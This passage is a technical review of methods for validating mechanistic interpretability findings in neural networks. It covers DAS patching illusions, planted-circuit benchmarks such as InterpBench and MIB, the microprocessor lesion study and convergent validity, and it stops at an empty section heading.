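*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden units (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3. Since h2 is always 0, the output equals x, which reaches it through h3.

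The other two units contribute nothing. h1 is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. h2 is *dormant*, meaning it never varies, though the output would change if it did.

Suppose we patch from a run with x′ = 3 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0). This copies the sum of h1 and h2 from the first run, which is 3, and keeps the difference between them from the second, which is 1, so the two units become 2 and 1. The hidden units are now (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3, as it would be if the patched direction represented the variable.

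| Patch from x′ = 3 into x = 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |
| h1 and h2, both whole | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching h1 and h2 whole has no effect. Patching along the direction changes the output because the direction combines the two units, so variation in h1 activates h2. A researcher who saw only that change in output might wrongly conclude that the network keeps x in h1 and h2.

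### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task. They paired sentences that differ only in which name comes first, and trained DAS on the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected.

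They measured the percentage by which a patch reduces the gap between the right name's score and the wrong name's score. At 100% the gap is gone, and above 100% the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

| Patch | Gap lowered by | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
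| Whole shared state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the shared state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned MLP direction closes almost half of the gap, while patching the whole activation that contains it slightly widens the gap. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part that cannot itself affect anything downstream. The activations separate the two name orders clearly along that part but much less along the rest of the direction, as with h1 and h2.

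After the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, its activations still contained a direction that produced the effect when patched, and the effect was even stronger. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so finding such a direction in the trained MLP isn't evidence that it has learned anything about them.

DAS can also succeed. The direction it learned in the shared state keeps most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, and it points roughly the same way (cosine similarity 0.78) as the direction the later name-copying heads are most sensitive to.

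### Are such effects illusions?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units.

Wu and colleagues' best argument is that the small network can be described in more than one way. Computing x − x + x also copies x, and the network's arithmetic fits that description. In a normal run, the direction (1, 1, 0) contributes x to the output, (1, −1, 0) contributes −x, and h3 contributes x. On this description, the first direction carries x just as h3 does, but the second cancels it. The patch changes only one of the two directions, which exposes structure that was already there. Makelov and colleagues concede that after a rotation of the coordinates, their "illusory"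 direction has the same role as h3. If someone established such a case in a real model, Wu and colleagues would count it as evidence of "latent causal structure".

They also object to the test that removes the disconnected part, because h3 fails it. In this network, changes to h2 and h3 cancel in the output when the change to h3 is minus twice the change to h2, so h3 has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

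The 20% figure holds only if the remainder isn't rescaled to length 1. The definition of a patch along a direction requires rescaling, which makes the hidden units (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output the full 3. The claim in a footnote to the reply that rescaling would make the loss larger is wrong for this network. But the objection still holds, because (1, 1, 0) leaves the same remainder up to scale and also gives 3. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. So the test doesn't single out h3 with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain after the disconnected ones are removed.

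Wu and colleagues doubt that the search in GPT-2 found anything, because the patch flips only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets 91.6% of the examples right. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together reliably flip the answer.

The −8% matters more than the dispute over the word when the question is which components produce a behaviour. Even if the MLP does contain two channels for name order that cancel, the layer as a whole passes nothing useful about name order to the later heads on ordinary text, so the claim that it helps the model choose the right name is false under either description. Makelov and colleagues point out a problem with the cancelling description. Every MLP between a component that sends a signal and one that reads it would probably contain such a pair, and it would be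 surprising if all of them were involved.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Learned directions often change the output more than the whole activation does, as 140.7% against 123.6% in GPT-2 shows. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. To first order, meaning as long as the output responds roughly in proportion to the change, a patch along v has the effect

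e(v) = (w · v)(Δ · v),

where Δ = h′ − h is the change between the two runs and w is the sensitivity of the output to each number in the activation. The patch moves the activation by Δ · v, and each unit of movement along v is worth w · v.

The effects e(v) over a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. The sum is exact in the small network because that network is linear. The directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and h3 have effects of 2, −2 and 2, which add up to 2, the effect of patching all three units. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. A part with a larger effect does not necessarily isolate the variable better than the whole state does.

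The formula also shows how far a part can go. If all pairs of texts share the same w, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and the average Δ. Its effect, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two. In the small network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2), so θ is about 72° and the multiple is 2.08. The best direction moves the output by 4.16, from 1 to 5.16, although the true answer for the other input is 3. A search for the largest effect would prefer it to h3, which gets the answer exactly right.

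### What the training objective adds

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, applied to the other text's answer. This loss keeps falling as that answer becomes more probable, even after its probability exceeds what the model would give it when reading the other text.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks including grammatical agreement, sentiment and recall of facts. They began at the readout, the last state before the output. Swapping that whole state has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole input, so the reference is known. DAS exceeded the reference in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task that met their criteria. Each model's median DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the reference. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle θ was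 79.7°, and the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 at that angle.

They then changed only the objective, to a squared error that penalises any departure from the reference. With the same initial directions, the learned effect was a median of 3.0% away from the reference, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

The same pattern appeared inside the six smallest models when the state was patched at one part of the sentence in one layer at a time. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was patched too. These DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the whole input.

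Attention mediates much of the excess. Patching along a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched position than patching the whole state does. Freezing the attention weights removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

Here, the learned effects still exceeded the whole-state effects when the squared error's target was the effect of the whole input. They came close only when the target was the whole-state effect measured at the same place. But setting that target requires measuring the whole-state effect first, and then the size of the learned effect adds no information about the network.

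The theory is only approximate inside the network, where DAS sometimes exceeded the predicted maximum. Comparing measured effects doesn't depend on the theory, but it doesn't establish whether a direction is the right one. The direction (1, 1, 0) has an effect of exactly 2, the same as patching all three units, so it shows no excess. The direction in GPT-2's shared state does show an excess, although it passed the other checks.

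*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether learned patches go through unused routes, by planting routes in four language models that stay inactive on every test prompt. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted routes for 81 to 100% of its successes, for three of the four kinds of route. The shares were lower on subject–verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, and ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 Small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2 Small, the pronoun figure fell below 5% when Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers, which again changed only the objective.

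### Why whole heads are less exposed

These findings give good reason to distrust a learned direction that contradicts a developmental signal, at least until someone has patched the whole state at the same place. They give much less reason to distrust patches of whole heads. Most of the interventions that researchers have compared with learning coefficients and susceptibilities replaced the entire output of a head or an MLP.

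A whole-head patch copies everything the head writes, so if the output contains two parts that cancel, both change together. No optimiser picks out the part with the largest effect. Someone who tests hundreds of heads and reports the largest effect will still overestimate it somewhat, but they are choosing from a fixed list.

The same arithmetic applies to heads, because each head is only part of its layer. If one head writes x and another writes −x, patching the first changes the output, while patching both does nothing. But each head has its own weights, so the division into two is part of the network, whereas (1, 1, 0) in the small network is one of infinitely many ways to divide the same three numbers.

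### Unnatural combinations

A whole state copied from a real text is one the network produces naturally, but it may not fit with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original text.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that mixing natural states can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The paper proves that unless the natural region is a box aligned with the units, some mixture of natural states falls outside it.

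A patch can move activations outside the region that inputs produce. Grant and colleagues call this harmless if later layers ignore the difference and pernicious if the difference activates a hidden route, and they stress that which one it is depends on the claim being made. Patching h3 alone gives (1, 0, 3), which no input produces, yet it identifies the right unit.

Patching a whole head can create a misleading effect. For example, two heads might both write 0 on one text and 1 on another, while a later unit computes max(0, a − b) from their outputs a and b. The heads always agree on natural text, so the unit outputs 0. Patching only the first head from the second text into the first gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the unit outputs 1. If the unit raises the score of the second text's answer, the first head seems to carry that answer, although it has no such effect in normal runs. This can happen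 even though the network often produces each of these values individually. Patching both heads together would reveal the error, because the unit would still output 0.

Something of this kind happened in a trained model, Pythia-410m, when Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped the whole states at the adjective and the verb between movie reviews with opposite sentiment. At two layers, this had about 120% of the effect of swapping the entire review, so mixing the two runs moved the output further than either natural run could explain. Of the seven models tested, only this one showed the effect.

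Liu and Chen also looked for unnatural activity in their four models without planted routes. After each successful patch, they limited every later MLP neuron they monitored to the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, and recorded how much of the decision disappeared. When they swapped the whole shared state at one position, no successful patch depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range.

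This is reassuring about extreme values but not about unusual combinations of values that are each within range. In the models with planted routes, the same check caught 80 to 94% of the false successes when the route pushed neurons out of their range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed inside it. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, and Liu and Chen didn't patch single heads, although doing so mixes the two runs more finely. Testing whether the patched state looks unusual wouldn't fill these gaps, because on the pronoun task the patches that succeeded through planted routes tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did.

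Dormant routes are not a reason to prefer developmental signals, which also depend on states that the network doesn't normally reach. In the small network, the weights feeding h1, h2 and h3 are 1, 0 and 1. Varying only the weight into h1 leaves the squared error unchanged, while varying only the weight into h2 or h3 raises the error with the square of the change. The learning coefficients are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so the dormant unit, h2, scores as high as h3, which carries x. Patching a whole unit, however, has an effect only for h3.

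## Planted mechanisms as the only ground truth

Researchers can tell which method is right about the three-unit network because Makelov and colleagues wrote down its weights. Nobody has written down what the heads of an ordinarily trained language model do. The argument that only planted mechanisms can serve as ground truth starts from this difference. In its strict form it runs:

1. Researchers can mark a method right or wrong only where they know the answer independently of every method under test.
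2. They know the answer in that way only where somebody put the mechanism there.
3. So nobody can settle a dispute between methods in an ordinarily trained model. Researchers can only grade the methods beforehand, on planted mechanisms.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *InterpBench*. They write that researchers don't know the true circuits of the models they care about, and so can't validate any procedure for checking circuits in those models. They also deny that circuits found by hand are ground truth, even well-studied ones. But they don't conclude that disputes about natural models are impossible to settle.

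### How far the argument reaches

Researchers can often show that a method is wrong without an independent answer, but they need one to show that it is right. For example, a negative estimate of a learning coefficient is wrong whatever the network computes. Makelov and colleagues cast doubt on a learned direction by finding a more effective one in an MLP with random weights. Passing such checks is far from enough to show that a method has found the mechanism.

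Planting is also not the only source of independent knowledge about a network's mechanisms. The architecture can provide it too, though usually only about what the network can't be doing. For example, a one-layer attention-only model cannot form induction heads, so a method that reports an induction circuit in one is wrong.

The conclusion has a bigger problem. Suppose one method gives the right answer on 90% of planted cases and another on 60%, and the two contradict each other on a yes-or-no question about a natural model. Exactly one of them is right. If the success rates carry over, the errors are independent and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the probability that the better method is right is

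(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

That is a good reason to prefer one answer, though not proof. A defender of the strict position can reject this inference only by saying that grades from planted models don't carry over to natural ones, and then it is hard to see what the grades are for. The inference therefore depends heavily on how closely planted models resemble natural ones.

### Compiling a program into weights

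The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to write it as a program and compile it into a network's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for transformers, using short programs written in RASP. The operations in RASP match the parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that gathers values from other positions becomes an attention head.

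Their main example computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the text "xacx", the compiled model works as follows:

1. An MLP writes 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these values over all positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler works out every value each variable could take, assigns the operations to layers, and gives each variable its own directions in the shared state. Here the shared state has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, and the other two each hold the result of one of the two steps. The model also contains an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because the architecture requires the two kinds of layer to alternate.

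In a compiled model, we know which head does the averaging without running an experiment. But compiled models are very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that each feature has its own direction, whereas features in trained networks are thought to share directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the shared state into fewer dimensions, while leaving all other weights fixed. Gupta and colleagues object that components made entirely of zeros remain all zeros.

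### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues instead train an ordinary-looking network to carry out a known program. They assign each step of the program to a head or MLP in a new transformer and train with three objectives:

- The network should give the right output on normal inputs.
- An interchange intervention on a step of the program and on its assigned component should give the same new output in both.
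- When they swap the activation of a component that has no assigned step, the output should stay correct.

An earlier training method used only the first two objectives, which aren't enough. Suppose a program computes 3x + 2 and a network adds up three components. The assigned component writes 3x + 2, the second writes x, and the third writes −x. For x = 1, the output is 5. Swapping in the assigned component's value from x = 4 gives 14, as in the program. But swapping in the second component's value from x = 4 gives 8, even though no part of the program corresponds to that component, and only the third objective penalises this.

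InterpBench contains 86 small models, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The main evaluation covered 16 models, which Gupta and colleagues trained until every swap in the validation data had the intended result.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the finished models with other replacement values. Only the circuit's components affected the output when replaced with means, but some components outside the circuit also affected it when replaced with zeros. The third objective allows this because it rules out those outside components varying the output, but not adding a constant to it. They accept that this result may mean the planted circuits "are not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero-ablation unreliable.

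This weakens the claim to independence. The answer key omits those components because swapping their activations changes nothing. Someone who counts constant contributions as part of the mechanism would write a longer key for the same network. So the planted truth depends on the choice of replacement value, which was also the main difficulty with patching as a standard. Compiled models don't have this problem, since their designers can read the mechanism off the program.

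### What the planted circuits showed about search methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to grade five methods of searching for circuits. Each method ranks the connections between components. Its score, called AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 on average.

ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components (p ≈ 0.0004). A random ACDC result would be higher than a random subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, on fewer tasks and partly against circuits found by hand, had not separated the two methods, so this result is a success for planted mechanisms.

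ACDC was not significantly better than edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates patching effects by averaging gradients over several steps. The version without averaging did badly. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, and suspect that training until every swap succeeded caused them. The small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. If so, the grades partly measure how the mechanisms were planted.

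### Known circuits in later benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared search methods mainly on four natural models, where no answer key exists. There they measured how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. They also trained one model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification. These are some of the results for that task:

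| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, distance from 1 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, averaged over steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
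| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching scored 0.28 on the planted circuit, worse than random scores, although the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. That may be part of the reason, but too little data would normally pull a score toward 0.5. A score of 0.28 means true connections tend to rank below false ones, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72.

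*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition, built on this benchmark, that scored submitted circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, which can be computed without a planted answer. Khan and colleagues add that the earlier benchmarks with known circuits test only whether a method finds the right parts, not whether it correctly describes what those parts do.

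Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness score on ten InterpBench models and four tasks in natural models. They replaced parts of each reference circuit to make alternatives of the same size, then checked whether the circuit with the better score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. On one planted task, when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the circuit that agreed less often got the better score in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an alternative. In those cases, its agreement rate was 61 percentage points lower on average.

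However, Geng and colleagues don't assume that the planted circuit is always better, and sometimes it isn't. On another task it agreed with the model on 97.8% of answers, while the circuits from each of four search methods averaged between 98.5% and 100%. So even in a model built for testing, the parts the trainers assigned may not be the parts that best reproduce the behaviour. As Bayat Makou and colleagues found with copying, structurally different circuits can also carry out the same computation, so a circuit that misses some planted connections doesn't necessarily describe a different mechanism.

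### Would these tests be fair to developmental signals?

InterpBench and MIB evaluate methods that search a finished model for circuits or variables. We have to infer from how the benchmarks' models are made whether they would test developmental signals fairly.

Compiled weights have no training history, so they have no per-token loss curves. Learning coefficients and susceptibilities need only one set of weights, but their theory assumes those weights are at a minimum of the loss. Gupta and colleagues note that for programs that output labels, the compiler only ensures that the correct label scores highest and doesn't minimise the usual loss. Ji and colleagues avoid that problem in trained models by measuring departures from the model's own predictions, which makes any weights an exact minimum of that measure.

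Even then, the zero weights cause a problem. Suppose a component has an input weight u and an output weight v, and adds uvx to the output. If the compiler doesn't use it, both weights are 0, and changing them raises the squared error in proportion to (uv)². A component that is used might have both weights at 1 and an error proportional to (uv − 1)². The learning coefficient is 1/2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the unused component from the used one, although curvature does. Trained networks rarely contain components made of exact zeros, so this failure would be weak evidence of how the method performs on them.

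Each InterpBench model took about one to eight hours to train on a single GPU, so anyone could repeat the training and save checkpoints. But the network would have learned from swapped activations as well as normal inputs, so a head might have taken on its assigned step before or after the loss curve showed better predictions. Learning coefficients would also be harder to interpret, because training fitted the weights to all three objectives rather than to the prediction loss alone. The small gradients might matter too, since the curvature of the predictions depends on squared gradients.

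Testing on planted mechanisms gives patching an advantage. The trainers trained the network until replacing an assigned component's value with its value from another input had the intended effect, and doing the same to any other component had none. Patching single components in this way therefore repeats the test that the network was trained to pass.

The MIB scores show that this advantage doesn't always help. Exact patching did worse than chance, while information flow routes, which makes no interventions and instead looks for similarity between one component's output and another's input, scored 0.71. This may be partly because training swapped whole components, while the scores concern the connections between them. With only one planted model, it is hard to say more. Information flow routes did much worse on the natural models, but the score there came from interventions, so it may have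 favoured methods that use them.

### What a neutral test would need

A test that favours neither developmental signals nor causal interventions would use a network trained only to predict text, with checkpoints saved during training. The network's mechanism would be known from how the data was constructed or from a proof.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. In nested-bracket tasks, a simple algorithm generates the answers and fixes the value of every intermediate variable, but knowing that algorithm doesn't reveal what the network learned. Ji and colleagues cite work showing that trained networks can solve such tasks without the attention pattern the algorithm suggests, and that they can contain variables they don't use. Their own study comes nearest to a neutral test of learning coefficients, but the evidence for its circuit comes from patching and ablation.

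When several solutions fit the data equally well, theory might indicate which one a network learns. *Patterning* (2026) uses singular learning theory for this purpose, under which Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lowest learning coefficient. That prediction could not serve as neutral ground truth, though, because the learning coefficient is one of the quantities under test.

A more modest approach is to restrict what the architecture can do. Researchers could train a two-layer attention-only model in which only heads 6 and 7 of the second layer can attend to other positions. The data, loss and checkpoints would all be normal. If induction needs two layers of attention that move information between positions, then only those two heads can fetch the repeated token. A method that named head 3 as the copying head would be wrong, whether it used developmental signals or causal interventions.

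This would establish only part of the mechanism, and the restricted heads might be so easy to spot that every method would pass. Researchers could make the test harder by leaving several heads unrestricted, but then they would no longer know which of those heads does the copying.

### Do grades carry over to natural models?

The published MIB scores allow a rough check of whether a method's rank on one planted circuit predicts its rank elsewhere. Apart from exact patching, nine methods have scores for indirect object identification in the planted model, GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The methods rank in nearly the same order on the two natural models (rank correlation 0.89). The planted model's ranking correlates at 0.35 with GPT-2's and 0.58 with Qwen's. Including exact patching changes the three correlations to 0.47, −0.03 and 0.65, so they aren't stable. Several of the methods are also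 variants of one another, and the planted and natural scores measure different things. Still, the results give little evidence that the planted ranking predicts the others.

Geng and colleagues found that planted models can make methods look better than they are. When they compared circuits from automated searches, the faithfulness score favoured the worse of two circuits more often in natural models:

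| Replacement outside the circuit | Planted models | Natural models |
|---|---|---|
| Value from another text | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The tasks and candidate circuits differed too, so planting may not account for the whole gap.

Planted models are also probably easier to analyze than natural ones. InterpBench usually assigns each step to one component and trains the others not to affect the output, which discourages backup components. In natural models, such redundancy is one of the main reasons methods disagree, as with the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B. Planted models of this kind therefore leave out many of the cases where researchers most need a reference.

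### Lesions in a microprocessor

The best-known attempt to test methods on a system with a known design comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors of a processor used in early Atari consoles. They then applied standard methods for studying brains to the simulated processor while it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

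The lesion experiment forced one transistor at a time to stay on and tested whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and breaking any one of 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. Someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of those 186 are dedicated to Donkey Kong.

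The transistors form adders and other simple circuits, which different programs use in different ways, so they aren't specific to one game. The lesion results were correct, since breaking these transistors does stop one game and not the others, but this effect doesn't show what a transistor is for. A patching result can mislead in the same way, because it can show that a head matters for a task without showing which step the head performs.

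Methods that only observe the processor did no better. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in producing it. A statistical analysis of how regions influence one another found some real links, but in Pitfall it missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, which holds the processor's working results, on the registers.

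Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways and that one should be cautious about generalising from these failures to brains. But many of the differences should make the processor easier to study. It has a single type of transistor, it is deterministic, and every part is open to experiment. They ask how methods that fail on a simple processor could be expected to work on a brain.

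### What a failure proves

Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for InterpBench, which they call a worst-case analysis. If a method cannot find the circuit in a small, single-task model, it won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. Success on the small model proves much less, because larger models perform many tasks and may pose difficulties that small ones don't.

Failure on a planted model is persuasive evidence against a method if the planted model is easier in every respect that matters to the method. A small planted model is easier because of its size, but its tiny gradients may make it harder for methods that rely on them. On MIB's planted circuit, exact patching did worse than random scores, yet it had the best score of any method on GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 score is itself based on patching, so it doesn't prove that exact patching found GPT-2's mechanism,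 but it suggests that the failure on the planted circuit is a poor guide to how the method performs on GPT-2.

A method's failure on a known system should count more against it if natural models share the cause of that failure. Jonas and Kording attribute the misleading lesion results to the choice of behaviour. Every game uses many basic operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single calculation. Language models share this problem, since the task circuits that Li and Subramani ablated were barely specific to their tasks. The processor's failure therefore applies to ablation experiments on whole tasks, and is a reason to test narrower behaviours, such as copying one repeated token.

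## Convergent validity: trusting agreement between methods

Psychologists have long tested their measurements by checking whether several imperfect measures agree, because they have no known answer to compare against. They can't, for example, create a person with a known amount of anxiety and check whether a questionnaire detects it. Under the convergence position, researchers test methods for studying neural networks in the same way.

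### Measuring something without a criterion

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes doing this by giving people the test, obtaining an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computing the correlation. Planted mechanisms allow this kind of validation, and someone who takes patching as the standard uses the patching result as the criterion.

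Cronbach and Meehl wrote about cases with no criterion. A construct is a property, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from its consequences rather than observe directly. If anxious people score high on a questionnaire, sweat before exams and avoid crowds, each result supports the others. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predicted relations a nomological network and gave more weight to predictions about very different things than to predictions about similar behaviour. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies the idea to language models. If theory ties reasoning to working memory, a model that scores very high on one and very low on the other casts doubt on the tests or the theory.

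We can treat "this is an induction head" as a claim about a construct. If the claim is true, the head should attend to the token after the earlier match, patching its output should change which token the model copies, perturbing its weights should raise the loss on repeated sequences, and no such head should form in a model trained on data without repetition. In the convergence view, none of these predictions defines an induction head, and we can keep the claim when one of them fails if we find out why it failed.

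### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that agreement can be misleading. Two questionnaires about different traits may correlate only because some people tick "agree" to everything. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with measures of the same trait that use different methods, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't correlate much with measures of other traits.

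For attention heads, the traits could be involvement in induction and involvement in bracket matching. The methods could be susceptibility and ablation. Each head then gets four scores: its average susceptibility on tokens that complete a repeated sequence and on closing brackets, and the average rise in loss on the same two sets of tokens after ablation. (We flip the sign of the susceptibilities so that a higher score always means more involvement.) Here are the correlations across heads, all of them invented:

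| | Susceptibility, induction | Susceptibility, brackets | Ablation, induction | Ablation, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility, induction | 0.85 | | | |
| Susceptibility, brackets | 0.80 | 0.85 | | |
| Ablation, induction | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 | |
| Ablation, brackets | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The diagonal shows reliability, the correlation of a score with a repeat of the same measurement on new texts.

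The two induction scores correlate at 0.60, while the two susceptibility scores correlate at 0.80 even though they concern different tasks. The scores therefore depend more on the method than on the task. This fails one of the Campbell and Fiske criteria listed in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomics: the same trait measured by different methods should correlate more strongly than different traits measured by one method.

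We can work out how little of the 0.60 correlation comes from induction. Suppose each score is the sum of four independent parts: the head's general importance, an effect of the method, the head's involvement in the task, and noise. The correlation between two scores is then the share of variance they have in common.

- Scores that differ in both task and method share only general importance, so its share is 0.55.
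- Scores with the same method but different tasks also share the method effect, which is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.
- Scores with the same task but different methods share general importance and involvement in the task, which is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.

The task accounts for only 5% of the variance. If the correlation had been 0.20 between different tasks within one method, and 0.10 when both task and method differed, the same 0.60 correlation between methods on the same task would have put the task's share at 50% and been good evidence.

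None of the three studies that compared developmental signals with interventions reports a matrix like this. Ji and colleagues made a related check and found that, over training, a component's Fisher trace followed the typical component's ablation effect almost as well as it followed that component's own effect. The small model also has too few heads to estimate the matrix precisely. With 16 heads, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.84. With the 384 heads of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interval would be about 0.53 to 0.66, if we treat the heads as independent.

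Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same problem in real data. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and correlated the resulting model rankings. Benchmarks for a capability such as reasoning or knowledge often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for other capabilities as with each other. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a concept.

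Low reliability also limits how closely two methods can agree. The highest correlation that two scores can be expected to reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so scores with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 can't be expected to exceed 0.63 even if they measure exactly the same thing. Circuit searches are often unreliable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes to the inputs or settings produce very different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that, about 73% of the time, two defensible analyses of the same model on the same task lead to different claims. The analyses attributed the behaviour to early layers in 47.9% of cases and to late layers in 43.6%. Researchers should check how consistent patching results are with each other before comparing them with susceptibilities.

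### Why the methods have to fail independently

Suppose two methods each answer yes-or-no questions about attention heads correctly 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, both methods are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. When they agree, their answer is therefore right with probability 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

Now suppose that 15% of cases mislead both methods, and that they otherwise err independently. Each is still right 80% of the time, but both are right in about 75% of cases and both wrong in about 15%. An agreed answer is therefore right 83% of the time, hardly better than one method alone. The methods also agree in 91% of cases instead of 68%, so a high rate of agreement can result from shared errors.

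The philosopher William Wimsatt discussed this danger in a 1981 essay. He called a result robust if several independent methods or models lead to it, and warned that results can seem robust when the methods or models are not independent. In his example from biology, many mathematical models led to the conclusion that selection between groups is weak because they shared simplifying assumptions that made it weak.

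### The case for induction heads

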